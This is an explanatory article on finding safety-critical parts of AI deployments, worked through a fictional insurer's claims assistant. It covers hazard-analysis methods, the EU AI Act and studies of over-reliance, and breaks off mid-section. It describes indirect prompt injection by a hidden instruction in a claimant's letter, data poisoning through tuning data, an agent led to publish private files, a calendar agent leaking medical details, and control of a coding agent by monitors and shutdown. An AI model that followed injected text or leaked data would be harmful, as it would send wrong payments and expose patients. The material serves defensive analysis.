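# Identifying the Safety-Critical Components of AI Systems

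## The parts of an AI deployment and what makes one safety-critical

An AI deployment is an AI model in use, together with the software, data and people around it. In most current deployments the model is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to take text as input and produce text as output. To use such a model, an organisation has to add other parts, such as a screen for people to type into, documents for the system to search, connections to other software, records of what happened and, often, a way to adjust the model with the organisation's own data. Each distinguishable part of the deployment is a component. The safety-critical components are those that can lead to serious harm, and identifying them lets the people responsible test and guard them first.

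*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a "large language model system" just as broadly, including prompts, safety policies, document search, memory, monitoring and the human operators. It sorts known attacks into eight lifecycle stages: data collection, pretraining (the long first training), further training that shapes how the model responds, packaging and supply chain, document search and memory, prompting, actions through other software, and deployment and upkeep. The model's maker usually handles the first four and the organisation deploying it the last four, although an organisation that trains the model further on its own data also takes part in the third. The stage matters because attacks with the same name can exploit different weaknesses. An attacker can "poison" training data, a document collection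 or the written description of a piece of software, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

### A claims assistant, and one request through it

The example in this section is a fictional health insurer whose clerks settle claims with the help of an AI assistant. All figures for the insurer are invented.

| Part | What it does | Figures (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Takes clerks' questions and shows the answers | 400 clerks, 2,000 answers a day |
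| Search index | Holds the documents the assistant can search | 2,000,000 documents |
| Access filter | Holds back documents the clerk has no right to see | An average clerk may see 150,000 |
| Model | Produces answers and requests for payment | None |
| Payment tool | Pays claimants | Up to €2,000 a payment, at first without approval |
| Log store | Keeps full conversations | 90 days |
| Tuning pipeline | Trains the model further on answers that clerks have corrected | Monthly, 5,000 answers |

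A clerk opens a claim for physiotherapy and asks the assistant to check whether the policy covers it and, if so, to pay. The interface passes on the request, along with the clerk's identity and the developers' standing instructions (the system prompt).

In the next step, retrieval, software searches documents or stored memory and adds what it finds to the model's input. The retrieval scope is the set of documents and records that the search can return for a given user and task. The average clerk has rights to 7.5% of the insurer's collection, so the access filter has to keep the other 92.5% out of that clerk's search results. For the physiotherapy claim, the search returns the policy terms, an earlier decision and a letter from the claimant.

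The claimant's letter came from outside the insurer, so it crossed a trust boundary when it entered the index. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties or parts with different rights or reliability. The model can't reliably tell that the letter crossed one, because it receives the developers' instructions, the clerk's question and the letter as one stretch of text. Suppose the letter contains an instruction to approve the claim in full, written in white type on a white background. If the model follows it, this is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows an instruction hidden in material the system reads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute the weakness to these systems using natural language as data, instruction, policy, evidence and plan all at once. They think markers around the untrusted text help but don't create a hard separation.

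The model now produces its answer and a request to pay €380 (invented). A tool is a function the model can call to act outside the conversation, for example to send mail or change a record. The model only outputs the request as a short piece of structured text, and the payment software makes the payment. An approval step between the two could require a person to accept or reject the action before it happens, but this insurer initially has none. A system is an agent when its model chooses and carries out a series of such calls, such as looking up the account, paying, and then writing to the claimant.

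The log store then records the question, the retrieved documents, the answer and the payment. At 2,000 answers a day, 90 days of logs hold 180,000 answers, many with medical details in them. Later the clerk notices that the assistant applied last year's limit and corrects the answer. The correction is added to that month's 5,000, which the insurer uses to tune the model, meaning to train it a little further so that its answers resemble the corrected ones. One clerk's correction therefore slightly affects the answers that all 400 clerks get. A mistaken or malicious correction would affect them in the same way. When an attacker places harmful examples in training or tuning data to change what the model does, this is called data poisoning.

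### What "safety-critical" means

Safety engineers start from losses and hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) gives an example from aviation, where loss of life is a loss and an aircraft too close to other objects is a hazard, a condition that may lead to a loss. At the insurer, a leaked medical file is a loss. An index that returns other departments' files to any clerk who asks is a hazard, even when no file leaks.

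Hong and colleagues define a loss as any event undesirable to someone with a stake in the system. For a simple hiking trail recommendation app that uses a language model, they identified 145 losses for 20 groups of stakeholders, including "increased costs" and "lack of personalization". Such a long list helps avoid oversights but is less useful for setting priorities, because nearly every part of a system affects something on it. For that purpose, it is more useful to define a loss narrowly as an outcome the people responsible will not accept, such as an injury, a wrongful payment or a leaked medical file.

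A component is safety-critical if its failure, misuse or compromise can lead to serious harm, either alone or combined with only a few other failures. Failure means an ordinary fault, misuse means someone using a working component for a harmful purpose, and compromise means an attacker gaining control of it. The definition allows only a few other failures because almost any component can contribute to a disaster if enough else goes wrong first. How many count as "few" is a matter of judgement.

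People also use "critical" for whatever the business cannot do without, and at the insurer the two senses apply to different components. If the interface fails for a morning, 400 clerks have to look things up by hand, which is expensive but hurts nobody unless a patient's treatment is waiting on an answer. If the log store failed, clerks might not notice for weeks, but a thief who copied it would have three months of medical details.

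Exposure to attack is different again, because it concerns how easily someone can reach a part, not what happens when they do. A public web page with the insurer's opening hours is open to the whole internet but holds nothing worth stealing. Outsiders have no direct access to the tuning pipeline, but an accidental or deliberate change there can still spoil every clerk's answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make a similar comparison between attacks. Tricking an isolated chatbot into breaking its rules may succeed more often than planting an instruction in the documents of a company's agent, but the planted instruction may be more dangerous if the agent has access to private files and email.

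A part also doesn't need a protective function to be safety-critical. The access filter has one, since it holds documents back, and it is critical because its failure can lead to a leak. The payment tool has no protective function, but it is critical because it takes actions, and it can send money to the wrong person while working exactly as its engineers designed it. Some protective parts are not critical. For example, if a filter that removes rude words from drafts fails, and only clerks see the drafts, the failure is of little concern to the insurer.

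### "Safety component" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses a similar-sounding term, "safety component", to help decide which AI systems are "high-risk" and so carry extra duties. Article 3(14) defines a safety component as a component of a product or of an AI system that "fulfils a safety function" for it, or whose failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

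The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition, keeping both halves and explaining the first. A component has a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the recitals, the provider of the system determines that purpose. The recitals also state that lawmakers made the change because they thought the old wording was unclear and feared it would extend the high-risk class further than the risks justified. The current wording is the version published in the Official Journal of the European Union, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

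The same amendment added new paragraphs to Article 6, which covers classification. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation. Paragraph 1b brings back in any whose failure would endanger health and safety. It omits property, which the definition includes, so it is somewhat unclear how the rules treat an efficiency system whose failure could wreck a machine but hurt nobody. These paragraphs apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

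An AI system with no safety function can still be a safety component if its failure could cause serious harm. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the amendment, give the example of a system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. A system that only schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort and wasted money. Similarly, the case for treating the access filter as safety-critical rests on its purpose, while the case for the payment tool rests on what its use could lead to.

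The legal test is much narrower than the engineering one. The European Commission lists optimising claims processing among functions that are not safety functions, and it excludes "purely financial loss" from endangerment. On that reading, the payment tool is not a safety component. The access filter probably isn't either, since it protects confidentiality, not health. In any case, being a safety component would not make a claims assistant high-risk, because that rule applies only to products under certain EU product laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and to critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply.

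Insurers come under the high-risk rules separately, through Annex III of the Act, which covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, with duties from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500. An assistant that handles claims but doesn't set prices seems to fall outside that entry, though an insurer would want a lawyer to confirm this. Either way, an insurer that protected only its "safety components" in the legal sense would leave its payments and medical files unprotected.

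### Four questions, and why the model alone does not settle them

Four questions help to find the parts that need attention first:

- How severe is the harm?
- How easily can a fault, a mistake or an attacker bring it about?
- Would anyone notice in time?
- Can anyone undo it?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose something similar for whole deployments, a priority score: R = f(E, F, I, D, O). E is exposure, meaning how many users, documents, tools and channels can reach the system. F is how feasible an attack is, I is its impact, D is the maturity of the defences and O is observability. They don't specify f, so the formula is more like a checklist than a calculation, and turning the answers into scores is a separate task.

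Impact matches the question about severity, while exposure, feasibility and defences together match the one about ease. Observability only loosely matches the question about whether anyone would notice in time, because it means whether the organisation can reconstruct events afterwards. The insurer's logs would allow that for 90 days even if nobody had looked at them while the money was going out. Reversal has no letter in the score, although the review questions include rollback plans. It needs its own question because it can outweigh the other three. An insurer may recover a payment from a known account, slowly and with some argument, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a stranger.

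Examining the model alone does not answer any of the four questions. Suppose the model wrongly writes, "The policy covers this treatment, and the amount due is €2,000." In a text-only chatbot, a clerk has to believe the sentence, open the payment system and enter the amount, and may well catch the error on the way. In the claims assistant, the same model, with the same accuracy, produces the sentence along with a call to the payment tool, which sends the money.

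Suppose one answer in a hundred goes wrong like this. The insurer then makes 20 wrong payments a day, worth €40,000, and loses €1.2 million if it first checks its accounts after 30 days. A part's worst credible loss is the largest loss it could cause before someone notices and stops it, so it depends on the delay as much as on the €2,000 limit.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang illustrate the general point with a string of text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. They describe a deployment as S = (M, C, D, T, A, H), where M is the model, C is the software that assembles its input, D is the data it can reach (not the earlier meaning of D), T is the tools, A is the authority people have delegated to it, and H is human oversight. The chatbot and the claims assistant have the same M but different T, A, and H. H differs because payments no longer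 go through the clerk.

They go further and argue that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size does. This is plausible, but they infer it from the structure of these systems and report no measurements. Model quality still affects risk. A model that made this error once in ten thousand answers would send a hundredth as many wrong payments through the same tool as one that made it once in a hundred.

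For finance and insurance, including claims processing, they recommend separating advice from the authority to carry out transactions. This would stop an insurer's assistant from making payments based on its own mistakes, but it wouldn't prevent wrong answers. If one of those answers reads "not covered" and the clerk passes it on, a patient may put off treatment and be harmed even though no payment was made.

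## Mapping the system and the losses to prevent

A wrong "not covered" can harm a patient without any money moving, so an insurer that began its search at the payment tool could easily miss it. It is better to start with the losses and work back to the parts that could cause them. For the claims assistant a short list will do:

- **L1:** A patient's health suffers because the insurer wrongly refused or delayed a claim.
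- **L2:** The insurer pays money it does not owe, or pays the wrong person.
- **L3:** Medical information reaches someone with no right to it.

None of these losses mentions the model or any other component. Google engineers give the same advice, to leave low-level details and causes out of a loss, in slides published by USENIX (2025), a computing association. If the insurer wrote "the model invents a payment", it would be deciding which component was to blame before examining the system.

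In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) find less obvious losses by listing the people a system affects, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. In their example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting. An agent that resolves calendar conflicts emails colleagues to move the meeting and mentions the appointment, so private information leaks without an attacker. A developer who had written down that users value privacy would have had a reason to check for this kind of leak. At the insurer, the same method adds the claimant, who never uses the assistant but has the most to lose from it.

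### Drawing the map

The next step is to list the parts, the data that flows between them, the identities under which they act, and the trust boundaries the data crosses. The simplest way is to follow one request and ask where each piece of data came from and who can change it, then repeat this for each source until the trail leaves the insurer's control. In the invented example of the physiotherapy claim, this turns up several parts that nobody at the insurer thinks of as AI.

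| Part | What the assistant gets from it, or gives it | Who can change or see the data | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning service | The text of claimants' letters | An outside company | L1, L2, L3 |
| Spreadsheet of yearly limits | The most a policy pays for a treatment | One person in the products team | L1, L2 |
| Register of bank accounts | Where to send the money | Call-centre staff | L2 |
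| Staff directory | The department a clerk belongs to, which the access filter relies on | The personnel office | L3 |
| Model provider | Receives each question along with the retrieved documents | An outside company, which can also replace the model | L1, L2, L3 |

The full map should have a separate column for identities. The clerk signs in under her own name, but suppose the payment tool signs in to the bank's software with one account that all 400 clerks share through the assistant. Every payment request then appears to come from the same trusted customer, and the bank's software has no way to identify which clerk asked for it, or whether any clerk did.

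The map should also show what each tool returns to the assistant. If the payment tool's message means only "request received", the assistant may tell the clerk that the claimant has the money even though the bank rejected the transfer.

### STPA, worked for the "issue payment" command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It builds on an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which unsafe interactions between working parts can cause accidents. Engineers have used STPA mostly in fields such as aviation, but Google's reliability engineers have adopted it for software, according to a USENIX article.

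**Losses and hazards.** The losses are L1 to L3 above, and two hazards matter most for payments:

- **H1:** A payment is under way that the policy does not support, or that is going to an account other than the claimant's (leads to L2).
- **H2:** A valid claim stands unpaid while treatment depends on it (leads to L1).

A hazard comes before the loss, so there may still be time to act. For example, if the bank sends payments at 6 p.m., someone can stop a wrong one at 5 p.m. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint. In this case, the assistant must not send money unless the current policy covers the claim and the account belongs to the claimant.

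A **control structure** is a diagram of who or what can command whom, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. At the insurer, the claims manager sets the payment limit, the clerk instructs the AI model, the model commands the payment tool, and the tool moves the money. Confirmations go back to the model, answers to the clerk, and monthly accounts to the manager. Each controller has a way of deciding and a picture of the situation, and STPA calls this picture the process model. The clerk's picture is in her head, while the AI model's is mostly the text in its input, so it will be out of date if a document in that input is.

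To find unsafe control actions, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would cause a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action, and the "issue payment" command has at least one example of each.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The model issues a payment when the only ground for approval is an instruction in the claimant's letter | H1 |
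| Withheld | The model issues no payment when the policy covers an operation and the clinic wants its money in advance | H2 |
| Mistimed | The model issues a payment before the claimant has confirmed a change of bank account | H1 |
| Kept up too long or too briefly | The model keeps weekly physiotherapy payments going after the treatment has ended | H1 |

The last row applies only if the tool can set up weekly payments, as the one in this invented example can, because a single payment is over in a moment. Adding more checks before paying, the obvious precaution against the problems in the other three rows, makes a withheld payment more likely.

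**Loss scenarios.** The analyst now asks how each unsafe action could happen. For example, the model could pay an unconfirmed account after someone rings the call centre in the morning, pretends to be the claimant and gives a new account number. The register shows the new number at once, but the claimant's reply to the confirmation letter takes five days (an invented figure). Because the register has no field for "unconfirmed", the new number looks like any other, and the model pays the caller that afternoon.

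Every part worked as its designers intended. The call centre followed its script, the register stored what it received, the model read the number correctly, and the payment tool paid the account it was given. Testing the model would not have revealed the remedy, which is a field in the register and a rule in the payment software that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts.

This is a lot of work for one command. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. It makes sense for the insurer to begin with the commands that move money, release records or change how the assistant behaves.

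### STRIDE, or listing threats part by part

Security engineers more often start from the parts. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft, is a checklist of six threats whose initials make up the name. The analyst draws a diagram of how data flows through the system and applies the checklist to each element. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) describes a standard table that narrows the six down according to the type of element. The payment tool is a running program, so all six are worth considering:

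- **Spoofing:** another program on the insurer's network calls the tool while posing as the assistant.
- **Tampering:** someone changes the amount on its way from the model to the tool.
- **Repudiation:** a clerk denies having asked for a payment, and the shared account leaves no proof either way.
- **Information disclosure:** the tool's error messages contain claimants' account numbers.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of requests holds up genuine payments.
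- **Elevation of privilege:** a clerk with no right to make payments gets one made by asking the assistant.

The first two are hard to find with STPA. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) applied STRIDE, CORAS and a security variant of STPA to a model of a ship. The STPA analysis identified 17 unsafe control actions around the pump that fills the ballast tanks. In one example, the bridge controller passes on wrong figures, the engine controller acts on them, and the ship takes on the wrong amount of water. Several of the 17 assumed that an attacker had taken over the engine controller, but STPA did not explain how that could happen. STRIDE was good at identifying how an attacker could get in, but it left out safety risks that need no attacker. At the insurer, an analyst using only STRIDE would have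 no particular reason to think of physiotherapy payments that continue after the treatment ends.

Sahay and colleagues also found that the STPA variant neglected confidentiality, and *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) reports the same gap and proposes adding data flows to fill it. This would be serious for the insurer, since L3 is a confidentiality loss. But the gap probably comes more from how people use STPA than from the method itself. Doshi and colleagues derived a privacy requirement for the calendar agent with an adapted STPA because they had listed privacy among the things users value. The insurer can do the same by treating "search the index" as a command that is unsafe when it returns results the clerk isn't authorized to see.

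*TRACE* (2026), which surveys methods like STRIDE, lists other weaknesses of STRIDE: the number of threats grows very quickly on larger diagrams, the results depend on the quality of the diagram, and there is no built-in way to rank the threats. It adds that the six categories don't address whether anyone authorised an action. This gap matters for indirect prompt injection, where the genuine assistant makes a genuine call to the payment tool for a reason no one at the insurer approved. *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* (2023) reports an earlier finding that STRIDE raises fairly few false alarms but misses many real threats.

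Sahay and colleagues recommend feeding the STRIDE threats into STPA, which seems right. The insurer could run STPA on its few dangerous commands, then use STRIDE on the parts those commands pass through to find how an attacker might cause each unsafe action.

### Listing what the system can do

Both methods need a list of things to examine, and for an agent that list changes whenever someone connects a new tool. The Agentic Risk and Capability framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, offers a way around this problem. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) divides an agentic system into components (the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory), design (how agents connect, who has which permissions, and what monitoring there is) and capabilities (the actions the system can carry out by itself). It lists 13 capabilities,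 including "Business Transactions", which covers exchanging money, services or commitments with outside parties.

Khoo and colleagues argue for listing capabilities mainly because tools are a poor guide to what a system can do. Several competing services let an agent search the web, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers keep code, can both read proposed changes and add new code. Rules written for each tool would soon be outdated and inconsistent. They also argue that an organisation can give more scrutiny to systems with more capabilities, and that people without technical training find actions easier to understand than tools.

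The first argument fits the claims assistant well. If the insurer changes payment providers, "can pay claimants" stays on the list and most of the analysis still applies. If the insurer installs a general database connector so that the assistant can look up claims, and the connector also allows changes, the assistant can now edit bank details. Someone listing capabilities has to write that down, even though "claims lookup" sounds harmless.

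But the labels are coarse. "Business Transactions" covers both a €20 payment to an account the insurer has paid for years and a €2,000 payment to one that first appeared this morning. An engineer who wants to limit payments also needs to know which software makes them. So the capability list is more useful as a source of commands for STPA than as a substitute for the list of parts.

The next step in the framework is a risk register. Each entry links a system element to a type of failure (the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions) and to the resulting harm. The organisation then rates each risk's impact and likelihood and sets aside those below its thresholds. This cut 38 risks to 10 for a hypothetical research assistant, and 48 to 25 for a hypothetical coding agent with a lower threshold. The examples show how the procedure works, but not whether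 it kept the right risks. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work.

They also suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short, but it would leave out any failure nobody has published yet, which might well include the unconfirmed bank account. They acknowledge that combinations of capabilities can create risks that remain after the controls are in place.

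### The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

A more fundamental objection, also based on combinations, is that looking for critical components is the wrong approach altogether. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how a system's parts and people work together and no part has it by itself. Analysts who study the dataset, the model and the interface separately miss the hazards that arise from how these interact. Several people may each let a minor issue pass, and the issues may add up to a serious problem that none of them saw.

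The examples so far support this well. In the calendar case, reading events and sending email are both ordinary actions, and the harm came from doing one after the other. Doshi and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which injected instructions led an agent on GitHub to read private files and then publish their contents. An insurer that hardened its three most "critical" parts might feel safe and still lose money through the unconfirmed account, where no part failed.

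The objection rules out ranking components by how often they break. The bank account register, for example, may never have broken. But parts still differ in importance because they occupy different places in the control structure. It is better to rank them by which losses their commands or data can lead to, and by whether anything further along can still prevent those losses.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), a comparison of three system-safety methods, provides some support for this reply. It models an AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One of its analyses divides the work into six functions, two of which stand out because of their position. The first merges new code, which requires combining the developer's request, the agent's code, the monitor's score and the company's review rules into a single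 yes or no. The second sets policies and permissions, which shape the work of the developer, the agent, the reviewers and the monitors all at once. If those policies gradually loosen, every safeguard weakens in the same direction even though nothing has broken.

The merge step matters because it controls what gets into the company's code. Counting connections would not have identified it, since other functions had as many or more. At the insurer, the payment tool has a similar role, and the people who set payment limits and access rules correspond to the policy function. Both can be near the top of the list even if they rarely fail.

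A component's role in the system can also change while the component stays the same. One of the systems Rismani and colleagues studied warns doctors in the Netherlands of likely sepsis in premature babies. The warning is only information if doctors are free to ignore it, but the software controls what they do if the hospital requires them to act on it. A false alarm then has a much greater effect, even though the algorithm and its error rate are the same.

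This reply answers only part of the objection. Some hazards, like the gradual weakening of many safeguards together, can't be traced to one component, so the insurer should keep a list of dangerous combinations alongside its ranking of components. The ranking also depends on how the control structure is drawn. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures from the same sources and identify different hazards. They decline to rank their own findings because estimating severity and likelihood requires operating data that outsiders don't have. The insurer has such data or could collect it.

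### How good the evidence is

The case studies are fairly convincing evidence that these methods find problems that testing the model would miss. Besides the sepsis warning, Rismani and colleagues examined software that sets insulin doses and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps of STPA needed few changes. A common cause of trouble was missing feedback between teams, which a model benchmark would not reveal. For example, developers may train a model on data that another group collected, when the two groups have no channel for reporting problems.

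Carlucci and colleagues found a different problem with each of three methods. With STPA, they found that a command to shut the agent down can come too late because the signal is delayed or the company's decision procedure is slow. With STECA, which checks a written description of a control structure for gaps, they found that published safety frameworks name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it. With FRAM, which traces how ordinary variation in people's work can combine, they found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. These findings all come from public documents about a generic company. Real companies may have someone with the authority to narrow deployment, and nobody has confirmed that the other problems occur in practice.

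The methods can also produce more hazards than a team can address. For the trail recommendation app, Hong and colleagues derived 1,159 hazards from 145 losses, then merged the hazards into 50. They designed safeguards for three: poor personalisation, missing monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. Their list also included recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which seems a more obvious starting point if the aim is to prevent serious harm. A language model did much of the listing, and identifying hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost under $2.

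Someone still has to judge the lists that language models produce. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or less of the STPA output from language models was correct. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats such a tool as a safety-relevant system that needs its own STPA. Trained people are also scarce, and Google writes that it needs more experts before it can use STPA widely.

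The evidence that any of this prevents harm is much weaker. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a study in which 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students used STPA, fault trees (which work down from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it) or failure modes and effects analysis (which works up from the ways each part can fail). STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took longer. The researchers counted requirements, so their results don't show whether the additional ones would have prevented an accident. Experienced engineers might also have done better with any of the three methods.

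Doshi and colleagues came closer to testing prevention. They wrote a formal model of the calendar agent and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without rules on where private data could go, the search quickly found leaks. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The result is encouraging, but it applies to a mathematical model of an agent and depends on how accurately that model labels private data.

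None of these studies compared losses between deployed systems whose developers had used a method and those whose developers had not. A fair comparison would be hard, because serious losses are rare and an organisation that pays for a hazard analysis is probably more careful in other ways.

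## Interfaces and over-reliance on wrong answers

Evidence about interfaces is easier to gather than evidence about hazard analysis, because researchers can deliberately show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it. Most of these experiments come from medicine. The insurer's clerks aren't doctors, but they also read an answer, decide whether to believe it, and do something that affects a patient.

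### How a wrong answer becomes a wrong decision

Suppose the clerk asks whether a physiotherapy claim is within the yearly limit. The model's input contains last year's lower limit, so it wrongly outputs, "Not covered. The claimant has used up this year's allowance." Whether the clerk then refuses the claim depends a good deal on the interface.

The clerk can't tell from the wording that an answer is wrong, because a model can write a wrong sentence as fluently as a right one. A colleague who was unsure would probably hesitate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists assertive phrasing, citations and neatly structured responses among the features that make a model's output seem authoritative. Models also tend to agree with the user, so a clerk who types "This one's over the limit, isn't it?" is more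 likely to get a yes.

The interface also doesn't show where the limit came from, although the software that assembled the model's input has a record of which document it used. A line reading "limit taken from last year's policy terms" might have been enough for the clerk to notice the mistake.

The assistant's answer also appears before she has read the claim, so she will probably read it for signs that it exceeds the limit. If she had added up the sessions first, she could have compared her own total with the assistant's.

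Finally, checking an answer takes longer than accepting it with one click. Suppose a clerk needs four minutes to find the policy terms and add up earlier claims, and 2% of answers are wrong (both figures are invented). Checking all 2,000 answers would take about 133 hours a day and find at most 40 errors, or one for every 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. For the clerk, 49 out of 50 checks would only confirm what she was about to do. If her manager also counts the claims she settles per hour, it is understandable if she stops checking. An interface that showed the relevant line of the policy beside the answer might cut each check to 30 seconds, and the time needed to find each error to 25 minutes.

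### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Over-trust is an attitude, while over-reliance is the behaviour of following a wrong output or delegating when one should not. Either can occur without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that trust influences whether people intend to rely on a system, but that people also rely on it to save time or reduce their workload. A clerk who has little trust in the assistant may still accept its answers when thirty claims are waiting.

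Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, usually in a questionnaire, and reliance by watching what people do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. Afterwards they asked participants how far they trusted the chatbot, and measured over-reliance by how much of the planted misinformation ended up in the submitted work. A survey in which the insurer's clerks describe themselves as sceptical is therefore poor evidence that they catch mistakes.

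Counting how often people accept an AI's wrong answers can overstate over-reliance, because they might have made the same mistakes alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions, and in the others the assistant ran unseen in the background. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they couldn't. The display therefore accounts for a difference of at most 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

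Another way to separate the two is to have people answer, see the advice, and answer again. The "switch fraction" is how often they change their answer to match the advice. For numerical answers, researchers can use the "weight of advice":

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a clerk first calculates that the insurer owes €300, then sees the assistant's figure of €380 and settles on €360, the weight of advice is 60/80, or 0.75. This isn't over-reliance if €380 was correct. The measure is informative only when researchers know the right answer and report results separately for good and bad advice. People can also rely too little on an assistant, and a clerk who ignores its correct answer that a claim is covered may refuse a valid claim.

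### Why a better model may help less than expected

The number of wrong answers that clerks accept each day is the daily number of answers, times the share that are wrong, times the share of wrong answers that clerks accept. The figures below are invented.

| Wrong answers a day | Share of these that clerks accept | Uncaught errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (2%) | 70% | 28 |
| 20 (1%) | 70% | 14 |
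| 20 (1%) | 95% | 19 |
| 30 (1.5%) | 95% | 28.5 |

If an insurer buys a model that makes half as many errors, but its clerks come to accept 95% of wrong answers, uncaught errors fall from 28 to 19, not to the 14 the insurer might expect. A smaller improvement could disappear. In the last row, the model makes a quarter fewer errors, but the number that go uncaught rises slightly.

Acceptance might rise because clerks would catch far fewer errors with the better model. An average clerk reads five answers a day. At first she meets a wrong one about every 10 working days and notices three in ten of them, so she catches an error roughly every 33 working days. With the better model, she meets a wrong answer every 20 working days and notices one in twenty, so she catches an error every 400 working days. Judging by her own experience, the assistant would seem practically never wrong, and she would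 have little reason to start checking again.

The insurer therefore needs to measure acceptance as well as accuracy, and to measure both again whenever it changes the model. It should also measure refusals and approvals separately, because a wrong refusal could lead a patient to give up on treatment, while nineteen wrong approvals of €20 are a minor expense.

### When people do worse than the model they consult

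Interfaces can also fail in ways other than over-reliance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine in February, reports a randomized trial with 1,298 members of the public. Participants worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action for each. The researchers assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

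| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Fewer than 34.5% | Fewer than 44.2% |
| Control group | No worse than people using the models | No worse than people using the models |

Over-reliance can't explain most of the gap in the first column, because someone who pasted in the whole scenario and copied out the answer would have scored about 95%. People might instead have left out an important symptom, misread the reply, or rejected a correct suggestion, which is the opposite of over-reliance. Bean and colleagues identify the interaction between user and model as the problem. The second column is harder to interpret, because the models alone were wrong nearly half the time and people may well have followed some of their bad advice.

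Doctors have shown a milder version of the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%.

A clerk at the insurer might ask the model whether the policy covers twelve sessions of physiotherapy without mentioning that the patient has just had an operation. Under this invented policy, a recent operation doubles the allowance, so the model's answer is correct for the question she asked but wrong for this claim. A form with a field for recent operations would help here, but a warning to double-check the model would not help much.

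The models in Bean and colleagues' trial all date from 2024, and later models may be better at asking for missing facts. Better test scores alone would not establish that, because in the trial neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures that appeared with real people. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before any public release, and the same advice applies to a claims assistant.

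### Training people to be careful

An obvious response is to teach users that language models make mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

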